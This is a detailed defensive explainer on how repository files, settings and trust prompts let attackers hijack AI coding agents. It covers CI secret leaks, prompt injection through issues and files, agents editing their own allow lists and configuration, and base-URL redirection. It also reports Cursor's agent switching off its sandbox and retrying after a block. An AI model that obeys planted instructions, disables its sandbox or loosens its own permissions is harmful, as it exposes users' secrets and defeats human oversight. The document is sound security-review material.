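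The first two attacks needed no action from the maintainers, because opening an issue or pull request started the workflow. The Copilot attack needed somebody in the project to assign the issue to the agent, but that person couldn't see the instructions on the page.

GitHub Copilot had the strongest defences. GitHub removed secrets from the agent's shell, scanned its output for credentials and limited its network connections. Guan got past all three because the secrets were still in the memory of the program that had started the shell, the scanner didn't detect them in encoded form, and the network rules allowed an ordinary Git push. It is therefore safest to keep secrets out of the job entirely.

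Techzine reports that GitHub first called the finding a known limitation of the architecture, then reopened the report and paid the bounty. GitHub's March roadmap for Actions listed more narrowly scoped secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic as planned features. The ratings and payments show that the vendors accepted the findings, but not that they removed the underlying weakness.

Elad Meged, of the security company Novee, found the same pattern when he attacked the vendors' own repositories. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) describes several flaws he reported in Anthropic's workflow. Anthropic fixed each one, and each fix helped him find the next flaw. By the last round, he could recover secrets without making an outgoing connection, changing a file or leaving a log entry.

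Meged blames the way the harness combines two individually reasonable decisions. It approves a command because the command looks harmless, then publishes the output by default, which exposes a secret publicly. Novee has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells automated security testing, but bounties from Anthropic and an advisory from Google support them.

Google's advisory for Gemini CLI had the maximum severity score, 10.0. Meged had used the settings Google recommended for workflows with untrusted input, but the tool failed to enforce a restriction when it ran a command. Google described its fix as an update to the trust model, which Meged considers more honest than treating each bypass as a separate bug.

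His finding about OpenAI's Codex is that when several stages of a workflow share a folder, one stage can write a file that the next loads as trusted context. Codex's sandbox protects only a list of known paths, so a file elsewhere can pass instructions to the next stage. Giving each stage a fresh copy of the repository prevents this.

A leak can also reach beyond the repository. Levi's *GitLost* describes a July 2026 attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents in Actions. Anyone could post an issue in an organisation's public repository and get the agent to reveal data from the organisation's private repositories. The attack depended on the agent's read access, so a token limited to the public repository would have protected the private ones.

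Researchers ran all these attacks as tests, and the results don't measure how often criminals succeed with them. The attacks relied more on text in issues and pull requests than on planted instruction files. In each case, though, the workflow or the vendor's default settings had given the agent access to something worth stealing.

### Entries to look for

Most of the risky entries in a devcontainer.json file have legitimate uses, so a reviewer should ask the project's owner why an entry is there before removing it.

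| Entry | What to check |
|---|---|
| `initializeCommand` | Any value at all, since it runs on the host |
| The five other lifecycle commands | Downloads, and scripts in the repository |
| `mounts`, `workspaceMount` | Folders outside the project, credential folders, Docker's socket |
| `privileged`, `capAdd`, `securityOpt`, `runArgs`, `build.options` | Options that remove limits or attach folders |
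| `${localEnv:...}` | Variables that hold a key, token or password |
| `features`, `image` | Unknown publishers, missing versions, commands in the image's label |
| `build.dockerfile`, `dockerComposeFile` | The other file, which can contain its own commands and mounts |
| `customizations` | Editor extensions and settings |
| `portsAttributes` | `elevateIfNeeded`, which can request higher permissions on the host |

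The security of a workflow depends more on how its entries combine than on any single line. A job that outsiders can trigger is acceptable if it has no secrets, and a job with secrets is acceptable if only trusted people can start it and only trusted code runs in it.

| Entry | What to check |
|---|---|
| `pull_request_target`, `workflow_run`, `issue_comment`, `issues` | Whether an outsider can start a job that has secrets |
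| `ref` or `repository` in a checkout step | Values that point to the contributor's code |
| `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout: true` | A written reason, and proof that no later step runs the code |
| `git fetch`, `gh pr checkout`, downloaded artifacts | Outside files that a later step executes |
| Titles, comments or branch names inside a `run` command | Text that the shell could interpret as a command |
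| `permissions` | Write access that the job doesn't need, or no limits at all |
| `secrets` | Keys that every step can read when only one needs them |
| `uses` | Actions without a full commit hash |
| `runs-on: self-hosted` | Machines that outsiders' jobs can reach or that keep files between jobs |
| `cache-mode` | Write access that lets a `pull_request_target` job change files other jobs reuse |
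| A step that starts an agent | Who can trigger it, which tools it may use, where it starts and where its output goes |

GitHub also lets administrators reject any workflow that calls an action without a full commit hash. In June, GitHub (2026) added central rules on which people and events can start a workflow, so that one carelessly written file doesn't expose the whole organisation. For the other entries, a person still needs to read the file and any script or local action it calls.

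## Settings that grant permissions or redirect traffic

A maintainer who runs an agent in CI approves its commands in advance in the workflow file. Developers do the same on their own machines in settings files, usually one command at a time.

These entries start no process when the tool reads them, so they are hard to detect by testing. Someone who opens a suspicious project in a disposable virtual machine and watches for new processes would probably notice a malicious hook, but not an entry that approves a command nobody has requested yet. The reviewer has to recognise the entry by reading it. The table lists the main setting names in Claude Code and Codex. Vendors rename and add settings, so a team should check these names against its installed versions.

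| What the entry controls | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Which commands run without a question | `permissions.allow` | Files in `.codex/rules/` |
| Whether the agent asks at all | `permissions.defaultMode` | `approval_policy` |
| What a running command can reach | `sandbox` | `sandbox_mode` |
| Which MCP servers start | `enableAllProjectMcpServers`, `enabledMcpjsonServers` | `mcp_servers` |
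| Where model requests go | `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` under `env` | `model_provider`, and `base_url` under `model_providers` |

### Allow lists and automatic approval

The harness skips the approval question when the agent's command matches a pattern in the allow list. A pattern for `npm test` lets the agent run whatever the project defines as its tests. A pattern for `node` is much broader because `node` can run any JavaScript program, and the same is true of `python` and `bash` for programs in their languages. Many public repositories contain approvals this broad, so finding one isn't evidence of an attack.

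Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, show how an attacker can use such an approval. In their scenario, a user asks Claude Code to build her a website like one she found online. She checks the agent's commands and, after it has repeatedly started a preview server and run tests, approves `node` for the rest of the session. The agent unpacks an archive of the other site's source code in a temporary folder and opens a page there. Claude Code then loads a skill from the archive without asking her. If the model uses the skill, Claude Code runs a command embedded in the skill's text, again without asking, because the command uses only programs she has already approved.

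Vendors also make mistakes in their built-in lists of approved commands. Claude Code used to run `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking for approval. Text hidden in a code file could lead the agent to read API keys and ping an address containing them, and the address lookup then sent the keys to the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) analyses this case and points out that the agent could run approved commands with any arguments. A reviewer therefore needs to check a rule's arguments as well as the program it names.

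Some tools replace the approval prompt with a classifier, a model that judges whether a command is safe. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's auto-review work this way, and users have to turn them on. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which a README recommended running a security checker before opening a pull request. When the user asked for security testing, the agent treated the script as part of the task and ran it, which started the attacker's program without an approval prompt. Because a classifier can make the same mistake as the agent, a settings change that turns it on needs an owner and a reason, just like a broad allow list.

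Allow lists can also leak secrets, because Claude Code saves approved commands along with any passwords in them. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that the security company Check Point found Claude Code's local settings file in 428 of about 46,500 published software packages. About one in 13 of those files still contained working credentials.

### Sandbox switches

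An approval setting determines whether a command starts, and a sandbox limits which files and network addresses the command can reach. A reviewer has to read the two settings together. In Codex, an `approval_policy` of `never` is reasonable for an unattended job with a read-only sandbox. With `sandbox_mode` set to `danger-full-access`, the same policy lets the model run commands without approval or sandbox restrictions.

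The agent may be able to turn the sandbox off itself. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes a test in which a web page hid a command for Cursor's agent behind a harmless-looking button, and the user approved it with one keypress. When the sandbox blocked the command, the agent switched the sandbox off and tried again, without any instruction from the page to do so. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor patched the flaw on 1 October. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who wrote up the research, said that agents had also switched off the sandbox without asking permission in the company's work on the Downloads folder. An entry that lets an agent retry blocked commands outside the sandbox therefore weakens the protection considerably, even if another line in the same file turns the sandbox on.

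### MCP servers that start without a question

Claude Code normally asks for approval before it starts a server defined in a repository's `.mcp.json`. The setting `enableAllProjectMcpServers` approves every such server automatically, including any added later. A team might accept this setting in one pull request to save colleagues a few clicks, then accept a new server months later, not realising that Claude Code will start it without asking. In Adversa AI's demonstration, the attacker supplied the setting and the server together.

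Check Point Research found a related weakness in Codex. If `CODEX_HOME` pointed into the repository, Codex started the MCP servers listed there without a prompt. Codex also trusted any entry that was present, without checking its contents. An attacker could add a harmless command, wait for the team to merge it, and then replace it with a malicious one. A record of approved servers should therefore include each server's full command as well as its name.

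### Addresses for requests and login tokens

Each request to a model contains the conversation so far, including any source code the agent has opened, and a key or token that identifies the user's account. The base address setting determines which server receives these requests. Many companies change it legitimately, for example to send requests through a gateway that records usage.

Whoever runs a hostile server at that address can read the code, reuse the token, and answer in the model's place. The harness treats the reply as the model's own output, so it handles any command in the reply like any other command from the model. Forever's researchers tried this with Claude Code. Help Net Security reports that the next time Claude Code started in the affected folder, the researchers' server could pose as the model and tell the agent to run commands with its sandbox turned off. A changed web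 address in a settings file can therefore be as serious as a hook.

The researchers advise users to check the project's `.claude/settings.json` for an `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, proxy or other endpoint they didn't set, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. A shell profile can set the same variable, and a scan of agent settings would miss it there. Check Point found a separate Claude Code flaw, since fixed, that could route a developer's session through an attacker's server. Deleting the address stops further leaks but doesn't cancel a token that has already leaked, so the user also needs to replace the token.

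### How one injection becomes lasting

Injected text normally loses its effect when the session ends, because the harness discards the conversation. It can last longer if it leads the agent to write something that the tool will load again. Settings files suit this purpose especially well because the model has to follow the injected text only once. The harness then applies the new setting in every session, even if a later model would have refused the original request.

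The GitHub Copilot vulnerability described earlier, made public in August 2025, worked this way because Copilot's agent could edit project files without approval. Reviewers can recognise the setting the agent added by its name, which begins with `chat.tools` and contains `autoApprove`. Accounts of the flaw give different CVE numbers (identifiers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities). CVE-2025-53773, a command injection in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio, matches the description best, but the number is worth confirming in Microsoft's advisory before entering it in a tracker.

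The coding agent Amp had a similar flaw in 2025. Injected text could lead it to change its own settings and so run arbitrary commands. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* classifies this flaw as a failure of tamper resistance, the principle that an untrusted component must not be able to alter the parts of the system that enforce its limits. An agent that can edit its own allow list breaks this principle, no matter how well the list is written.

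Making settings files read-only for the agent would have blocked both changes, but it is less practical when the developer wants the agent to edit configuration. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, September 2025) describes an attack that relies on this situation. A developer asks the agent to set up a tool, and the agent finds an online guide that an attacker has written or altered. Following the guide, the agent adds a command to a configuration file. The edit looks normal because the developer asked for one. The command then runs every time the developer builds the project or starts the tool.

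Developers rarely reopen a configuration file that works, a habit the researchers call "configure and forget". In their user study, more than half of the participants left configuration tasks to agents. The researchers inserted a command in all nine combinations of agent and editor they tested, and could run arbitrary commands with every agent except Cursor. Two major vendors had acknowledged the reports by the time the researchers submitted the paper. The tools have changed a lot since then, but developers now delegate at least as much configuration work, and an approval prompt gives little protection when the developer expects the edit.

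### The file in the Downloads folder

A lasting change does more damage when the agent writes it to a file with user scope. The clearest example so far is a case Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. The company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from an unexplained AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder.

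*AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes a file that, in a section near the end, told Codex to add an MCP server called "project tools" to `~/.codex/config.toml`, the user-wide settings file. The server's start command installed a package through `launchctl`, a macOS program that launches background jobs, which kept the installation outside Codex's control. The file also told Codex to start a second session with the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`.

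Deleting the AGENTS.md file would not remove the new server, so someone who finds such a file also has to check the user-level settings.

Forever ran the customer's file unchanged in an isolated virtual machine and wrote its own CLAUDE.md to test Claude Code.

| What the agent did | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| Codex ran the attacker's program | More than 90% |
| Claude Code redirected its requests to the researchers' server | About 50% |
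| Claude Code ran code from that server in the same session | About 20% |

The Claude Code figures are harder to interpret because sources disagree about what the 50% measures. Help Net Security applies it to the settings change, Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* to the whole chain of steps, and Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) to running remote code. Help Net Security's reading fits best with the separate figure of about a fifth for code that ran in the same session. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve such a change, and it's unclear how often somebody did so in these tests. The two agents' figures also aren't directly comparable, because each agent faced a different file with a different goal. The researchers still found Claude Code much harder to fool.

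Forever could not determine how the file reached the customer's machine. Its demonstration shows that a website could have saved it there, but not that an attacker used this route. The news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, and David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked for approval first. `launchctl` exists only on macOS, while the known malware campaign behind function-color targets Windows, so it's unclear what the package would have done on a Mac if the installation had succeeded.

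The attack also requires someone to start an agent in the Downloads folder. Weizman said people do this to tidy the folder or to work on something they just downloaded. About half of Forever's customers had run a coding agent there, and Clubic reports more than 1,300 starts of Claude Code there. These figures come from companies that pay to have their agents monitored, so they may not represent developers in general.

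Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. Help Net Security's account includes no reply from either company. OpenAI did respond to a similar report from NVIDIA, which showed that a compromised library could write an AGENTS.md file for Codex. OpenAI concluded that this added no significant risk beyond that of the compromised library. That argument doesn't apply to the Downloads case, where the attacker starts with no code on the machine and only needs to get a text file into a folder.

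### Context privilege escalation

The Downloads attack turned text in one folder into a setting for the whole machine. In September 2026, Li and colleagues defined this kind of movement in general terms and tested 12 harnesses for it: Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Kimi CLI, Aider, OpenCode, Cline, Goose, Pi-mono, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent.

They describe each source of text in the model's context by its content, role and scope. The role is the level of authority that the harness gives the text. OpenAI's models, for example, have five roles, which from highest to lowest are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Model developers train models to prioritize higher roles when instructions conflict. Scope works as described earlier, with a single session as the narrowest level.

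Message-role escalation happens when an attacker's text moves from a source with a lower role to one with a higher role. A web page normally enters the context as tool output, but if text on the page leads the agent to copy a sentence into the project's instruction file, that sentence is loaded in the next session with the user's or the system's authority. Cross-scope escalation, which the same edit can also cause, happens when the text moves to a source that lasts longer or applies more widely, as in the Downloads case.

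The role assigned to a file's text depends on the harness as well as the file. Codex and Claude Code load a project's instruction file as user text, while Cline, Kimi CLI, OpenCode, OpenClaw, Pi-mono and Qwen Code load it as system text.

CoRA, a tool built for the study, finds the sources by having a language model read a harness's code and list the places the harness loads text from. CoRA then puts a random string in each place, starts the agent and checks whether the string appears in the request to the model. It identified 463 possible sources and confirmed 282. Of these, 183 entered the context with the system role, 74 applied to all of the user's projects, and 97 were in configuration files.

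The paper's introduction calls all 282 sources vulnerable, but this check showed only that text placed in them reaches the model. A second experiment tested the attacks themselves on 1,761 possible routes, each pairing a lower source with a higher one. For each route, the researchers placed an instruction in the lower source, let the agent run, removed the instruction, and started a new session with an unrelated request. With GPT-5.5, the text had reached the higher source and loaded in 1,315 cases, and the model followed it in 1,034 of those (59% of all routes).

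Li and colleagues regard their results as a lower bound, because a human attacker could write more persuasive instructions than their simple template. But the results could also be too high, because their instructions told the agent exactly how to write to the target file, and the final action was harmless, such as adding a tag to a reply. A model might refuse more often if asked to steal a password.

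Ten of the 12 agents could change their own configuration files when the user had turned off approval prompts. Claude Code and Aider still asked for approval. This protection can fail when a developer uses several agents. In another of the study's scenarios, a malicious commit message led Claude Code to insert a comment at the top of a source file. Aider, which was watching the project for comments addressed to it, treated the comment as an instruction and changed Claude Code's settings.

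In the Cline case, careful prompting does not prevent the attack. A project maintainer asks the agent to check a GitHub issue, warns that it may contain an injection, and tells the agent to print any such text without following it. He has allowed the agent to read and edit files but not to run commands. The model detects the injection and prints it as he asked. But Cline looks for tool requests in the model's printed output, so it mistakes the quoted text for a request and writes two files. One contains instructions for future sessions to accept the attacker's pull requests without review. The other is Cline's user-wide settings file, with automatic approval for commands turned on. Because the agent can edit that settings file, permission to edit files also lets it run commands.

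Gemini CLI's sandbox had a similar gap. A malicious project could lead the agent to save an instruction with its built-in memory tool, which wrote to the user's global GEMINI.md even when the sandbox was on. The instruction then applied to every other project and remained after the user deleted the malicious one.

The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of all 12 harnesses, and OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged the report. Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline have released new versions to reduce the threat, but the paper doesn't describe the changes, so a team can't tell from it which routes are still open. Li and colleagues want vendors to publish a list of every source their harness loads, with its role and scope. Until vendors do, a team can repeat CoRA's basic check by hand by putting a random word in a user-level instruction file, starting a session in an unrelated project,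 and asking the agent whether it can see the word.

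## What a trust prompt does and does not establish

Most of the entries described so far take effect only after someone trusts the folder that contains them. When researchers report that a project's settings ran a command, vendors often reply that the user agreed to it by trusting the folder. Whether that reply is fair depends on what the tool blocked before showing the prompt, what it told the user, and how much the user's approval covers.

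### What each tool withholds

VS Code calls its version Workspace Trust. According to Microsoft's *Workspace Trust*, a new folder now opens in Restricted Mode, with a banner across the top instead of a dialog. The user can read and edit files, but VS Code blocks agents, the terminal, tasks and debugging. It also ignores workspace settings that could name a program to run, and disables or limits extensions that haven't declared support for the mode. If the user tries to run a task or open a terminal, VS Code asks whether they trust the folder. A malicious extension that is already installed can ignore Restricted Mode.

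Claude Code shows a trust dialog when someone starts an interactive session in an unfamiliar folder. According to Anthropic, project settings that pre-approve commands, give access to extra directories, add plugin marketplaces or set most environment variables take effect only after the user accepts. The project's deny and ask rules apply immediately because they only restrict the agent further. Servers in `.mcp.json` have a separate approval prompt.

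Codex ignores a project's entire `.codex` folder, including hooks and rules, until the user trusts the project. OpenAI also lists keys that Codex ignores in project files even in trusted projects, such as the address of the model server and the command that sends notifications. A trusted repository's `config.toml` therefore can't redirect a developer's requests to a stranger's server.

Gemini CLI can open an untrusted folder in a "safe mode", where it ignores the project's settings and `.env` files, doesn't connect to MCP servers and asks before using any tool. But according to Google's *Trusted Folders*, the folder trust feature, including safe mode, is off by default. SafeDep assumed in its account of the Miasma worm that Gemini CLI asks about every unfamiliar folder, so its account may hold only for users who have turned the feature on.

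| Tool | How the user answers | Where the tool keeps the answer |
|---|---|---|
| VS Code | Banner or the Workspace Trust editor | A list of trusted folders, visible in that editor |
| Claude Code | Dialog at the start of an interactive session | `~/.claude.json` |
| Codex | Dialog on the first run in a folder | `config.toml` in `~/.codex`, as a `trust_level` for each project |
| Gemini CLI | Dialog, if the feature is on | `~/.gemini/trustedFolders.json` |

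The Codex row is based on a source code change, *Handle "Don't Trust" directory selection in onboarding*, which added "untrusted" as a second possible value. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI store the user's answers to trust prompts in ordinary files in the home folder. Any program running with the user's permissions can probably edit those files, so an entry doesn't prove that a person gave the answer.

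### The argument for consent

The vendors' position is that a trusted folder's configuration has the user's consent. That follows if four premises hold:

1. Nothing from the folder runs before the user answers.
2. The prompt shows enough for the user to judge the folder.
3. The answer stays valid when the files change.
4. The answer covers only the folder that the prompt named.

If something runs before the user answers the prompt, the user has not consented to it. If one of the other premises fails, the user did agree to something, but it may differ from what ran.

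### Claude Code acted before the user answered

Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three flaws in Claude Code that they found for Check Point and reported between July and October 2025. In two of them, Claude Code acted on the project's settings while the trust dialog was still unanswered.

The first of these involved MCP servers. The researchers declared a fake server whose start command opened the Calculator app, and used the project's own settings file to approve the server automatically. Calculator opened on top of the unanswered dialog, so the repository's settings had in effect replaced the user's consent. Check Point lists this flaw as CVE-2025-59536. Anthropic fixed it on 22 September 2025, and Claude Code no longer starts such servers before the user approves, whatever the repository's settings contain.

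The researchers found the other flaw, CVE-2026-21852, almost by accident. They had set `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL` in the project's settings to send Claude Code's traffic through a proxy on their own machine so they could read it. Before they responded to the trust dialog, Claude Code sent several requests, each with their full API key. An attacker could have used the same setting in a repository to send a user's key to the attacker's server.

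A stolen key could also expose a team's shared files. Anthropic lets several keys share a cloud workspace, and its interface blocks downloads of files that users have uploaded. The researchers used a key to ask Claude for a copy of such a file and could download the copy. Anthropic fixed the key leak on 28 December 2025 by preventing Claude Code from sending requests until the user accepts the dialog.

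VPN Central's *Claude Code Vulnerabilities Enable RCE and API Key Theft via Malicious Repos* lists 1.0.111 and 2.0.65 as the patched versions, and any copy updated in 2026 should be newer than both. OffSeq's *Caught in the Hook* listed no known exploitation of CVE-2025-59536 as of 5 November 2026.

Those fixes didn't end the problem. Crosley, a software blogger, reports two more advisories about ways to bypass Claude Code's trust dialog, published within 37 days of each other, and advises upgrading past version 2.1.84. He argues that a tool should interpret nothing in a folder until the user has trusted it. This rule is hard to follow because tools are designed to be ready when the user starts typing.

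### GitSpawn: a setting inside .git

An agent that starts in a Git repository usually runs commands such as `git status` in the background to find the current branch and any changed files. Git then reads the repository's settings in `.git/config`. One of them, `core.fsmonitor`, can name a program that Git runs to find changed files quickly in large projects. If an attacker has written that setting, Git runs the attacker's program.

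On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line agents under the name GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports that the program runs with the user's permissions, outside the agent's sandbox and without an approval prompt. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, it ran before the user accepted the trust prompt. It ran before the user logged in to Qwen Code, and at the first keystroke in Grok Build.

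`git clone` doesn't copy the setting. It creates a new `.git` directory with a fresh `config` file on the recipient's machine and downloads only the project's files and history. Later fetches and pulls don't copy the other side's `config` either. Sharing the project through a zip archive, shared drive, sync folder or USB stick copies the whole `.git` directory, including the sender's `config`.

That limits the attack, but it is still plausible. Colleagues and consultants often share projects as folders, and the fake job assignment that Appaji received was an archive containing a malicious Git hook. GitSpawn requires less from the victim, because a Git hook runs on an event such as a commit, while GitSpawn's program runs when the agent explores the project.

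The Hacker News lists the following versions. The open flaws are those that Manifold could still reproduce on 1 September.

| Tool | Status |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, checks at start-up | Fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, `claude ultrareview` command | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Codex Desktop for macOS | Fixed in 26.519.22136 |
| Codex Desktop for Windows | Fixed in 26.519.21041, or 26.519.2081.0 from the Microsoft Store |
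| Cursor | Fixed |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | Open in 1.0.13 |

The vendors may have closed the open entries since then. Claude Code, for instance, had reached version 2.1.277 by 18 September. Teams using these tools should check the release notes for their own versions before relying on the table.

A later release can also undo a fix. The security company Sonar noted that Claude Code stopped running `git status` before the trust dialog in version 2.0.34, in November 2025, although a related problem remained. Manifold found that the old start-up behaviour had returned in version 2.1.193, released in June 2026. Older editors had similar flaws, which VS Code fixed in version 1.63.1 and JetBrains in 2021.3.1. In each case, a convenience feature that nobody had thought of as running project code ran before the trust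 prompt.

Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* relays Manifold's advice to read `.git/config` before starting an agent in a repository that was received as files rather than cloned. Any setting there that names a program is suspect, not only `core.fsmonitor`. Cloning the repository from an address supplied by the sender avoids the problem.

Git added the `safe.bareRepository` setting as a protection in 2022, but it didn't stop the planted program when grith, a company that sells a security layer for agents, tested it on Git 2.43.0. Setting `core.fsmonitor` to an empty value on each Git call did stop the program, but the agent's developers have to do that for the commands the agent runs on its own.

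An archive can also contain a `.claude/settings.local.json`. Claude Code applies the allow rules in that file without waiting for trust as long as Git doesn't track it, on the assumption that an untracked file belongs to the user. A file from somebody else's archive might also be untracked. Anthropic describes further conditions, so the behaviour needs testing, but deleting the file from a received project does no harm.

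### How much the prompt shows

The remaining flaw that Donenfeld and Vanunu reported concerned what the user knew when agreeing to the prompt. After planting a session-start hook that opened Calculator, they started Claude Code and chose "Yes, proceed". The hook ran immediately. They had expected Claude Code to ask again before each command, as it does for commands the agent proposes, because the dialog said it might execute files "with your permission". Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, finished in late August 2025. Hooks still run once the user agrees, so the fix only gives users better information before they do.

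PromptArmor's *OpenAI Codex PSA on Malicious Config Files* makes a similar complaint about Codex. In February 2026, Codex's trust dialog asked whether the user trusted the directory's contents, warned of a higher risk of prompt injection, and let the user only continue or quit. If the user continued, Codex also loaded the project's `config.toml` and started the MCP servers listed there, which the dialog didn't mention. A developer could reasonably have continued believing that the sandbox and approval questions would contain an injection, but neither applies to a server that the harness starts by itself.

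PromptArmor, a security company, reported this on 14 February. Two days later, it was told that the user was already accepting the risk and that Codex was working as intended.

Codex has since added a separate check for hooks. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at start-up, and Codex skips each command hook until the user has approved its exact definition. Datadog's researchers then found that they could get the same result without a hook by using an MCP server in the project's Codex settings, because the server started after the user trusted the folder, with no second review.

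In Claude Code, the researchers changed `PATH`, the variable that lists where the system looks for programs. Claude Code's start-up checks then ran a program called `git` from inside the repository. This required neither a reply from the model nor approval for a command. Datadog is developing a product that monitors agents, but a reviewer can use the finding without it by asking for an explanation when a project's `env` block sets `PATH`.

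Gemini CLI gives the user the most information before they decide whether to trust a folder. It scans the folder and lists the commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills and settings it would load, and flags any that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox. The user can then spot an unexpected hook, but still has to open a script to find out what it does. Few people will see the list if they have to switch the feature on first.

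VS Code lets the user read the project for as long as they like before deciding whether to trust it. Its Workspace Trust editor also links to the workspace settings that VS Code does not apply until the project is trusted. This helps a careful reader, but the user has to look for the information.

Many people accept trust prompts without checking what they are approving. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* warns of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to commands the more often they approve them. The same probably applies to trust prompts, since they appear with every new project and the projects are nearly always harmless.

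Claude Code also now asks users fewer questions after the trust dialog. Anthropic has made auto mode, which users previously had to turn on, the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a classifier reviews most of the agent's actions instead of the user, so whether to trust a folder is one of the few decisions the user still makes.

### When the files change after the answer

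Each of the four tools ties trust to a folder's location and doesn't record what the folder contained when the user agreed. In PromptArmor's example, a developer clones a safe open-source project and trusts it. Later, somebody adds a malicious `config.toml`. The developer pulls the new commits and starts Codex, which loads the file without a new trust prompt. Existing contributors to the repositories that Miasma infected faced the same risk with Claude Code hooks.

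In 2025, Cursor's approvals for MCP servers had this weakness. Check Point Research found that Cursor tied each approval to the server's entry but not to the command inside it. As with the Codex flaw described earlier, an attacker could replace a harmless command after a colleague had approved it, and Cursor would run the new one the next time the colleague opened the project. The researchers named the flaw MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor 1.3, released in July 2025, asks for approval again after any edit to an entry. A team that sets a minimum version in its policy should confirm the number in Cursor's advisory.

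Codex now protects its hooks in a similar way. It records a hash of each hook's definition and prompts the user again if the definition changes. The hash, a short fingerprint of the definition's text, doesn't cover the script that the hook runs, so an attacker can edit the script without triggering a new prompt. Project MCP servers had no such check in Datadog's tests.

According to Microsoft, MCP servers defined in a project's `.vscode/mcp.json` or `.mcp.json` inherit the folder's trust in VS Code, while a change to a server from another source can trigger a new trust prompt. A new command in the user's own settings may therefore prompt the user, but the same change in a pulled commit apparently won't. The prompt matters more for the project's file, because colleagues and outsiders can write to it.

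Cursor's rule for MCP entries and Codex's rule for hooks prompt the user only when an entry that can start a program has changed, so the user has one specific thing to check. This is a better compromise than asking again after every pull, because active projects change daily and developers would soon accept the prompt without reading it.

### Folders and sessions the prompt never showed

When a user trusts a parent folder in VS Code, that trust extends to every subfolder. Microsoft suggests keeping one parent folder for trusted repositories and another for unfamiliar ones. This works well if people stick to it, but if a developer clones a stranger's project into the trusted folder out of habit, VS Code opens it with everything enabled and without a prompt. The usual "Don't Trust" button is also missing, because the project inherits its trust from the parent folder.

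Gemini CLI offers the same choice in its dialog. Crosley advises Claude Code users not to trust a broad folder such as `~/Projects` and to narrow the trusted paths in `~/.claude.json`. Anthropic limits the worst case by making trust last only for the session if someone starts Claude Code directly in their home directory.

An answer to one program's trust prompt can also apply in another program that never showed a prompt. When Gemini CLI is connected to an editor, it uses the editor's trust decision for the folder and checks its own list only if the editor has not provided a decision. VS Code automatically trusts GitHub Codespaces and running Docker containers that a developer attaches to, on the grounds that these are managed environments. That trust may be misplaced if the container's definition came from the repository.

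A program that starts this way can also act outside the trusted folder unless a sandbox prevents it. The folder may contain files from anyone, as the Downloads case showed.

No trust prompt appears when a tool runs without a person present, such as on a CI server. Until April 2026, Gemini CLI automatically trusted the project folder in such runs. *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, gives Google's explanation that malicious environment variables in the project's `.gemini` folder could then run code, for instance when a workflow reviewed a stranger's pull request. Version 0.39.1 removed the automatic trust.

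If folder trust is on, Gemini CLI now stops with an error in an untrusted folder unless the workflow passes `--skip-trust` or sets an environment variable. The variable is `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in Google's advisory but `GEMINI_CLI_TRUST_WORKSPACE` in the documentation, so a search of workflow files should include both. Using either the flag or the variable approves in advance whatever the folder contains on every future run, including a branch that nobody has read.

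### The dispute over workspace trust

Forever Security's research on built-in browsers made the disagreement public in 2026. The company found that an HTML file in a project could read any file on the machine if the developer opened it in the browser inside VS Code, Codex or Claude Desktop. Its test project looked like a dull financial report. When the developer asked the assistant to set the project up, the assistant offered a link to the HTML file. After one click, the page collected SSH keys and npm tokens from Forever's machine and sent them out.

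Help Net Security reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, citing Workspace Trust. OpenAI had not replied to a report from 27 July. Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October.

Vendors have a serious case for trust prompts, which Dias (2021) explained in *Workspace Trust* when VS Code introduced the feature. To contribute to a project, a developer has to install its packages, build it and run its tests, and each of these runs the project's code. The editor can't tell whether that code is malicious, because a harmful build step looks like any other. The developer knows whether the code came from an employer, a friend or a stranger, which is the most useful fact available.

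VS Code used to add a warning wherever somebody found a risk. Dias describes this as a game of Whack-a-Mole that left users with many slightly different questions and no overall protection. VS Code replaced these warnings with a single question and a mode that keeps the project's code from running if the user answers no.

On this view, Forever's browser attack adds little. The developer had trusted the project, and a trusted project can already run a program that reads SSH keys directly. Blocking the attack would leave the other routes open and might make a trusted folder seem safer than it is. The same reasoning explains OpenAI's reply to PromptArmor.

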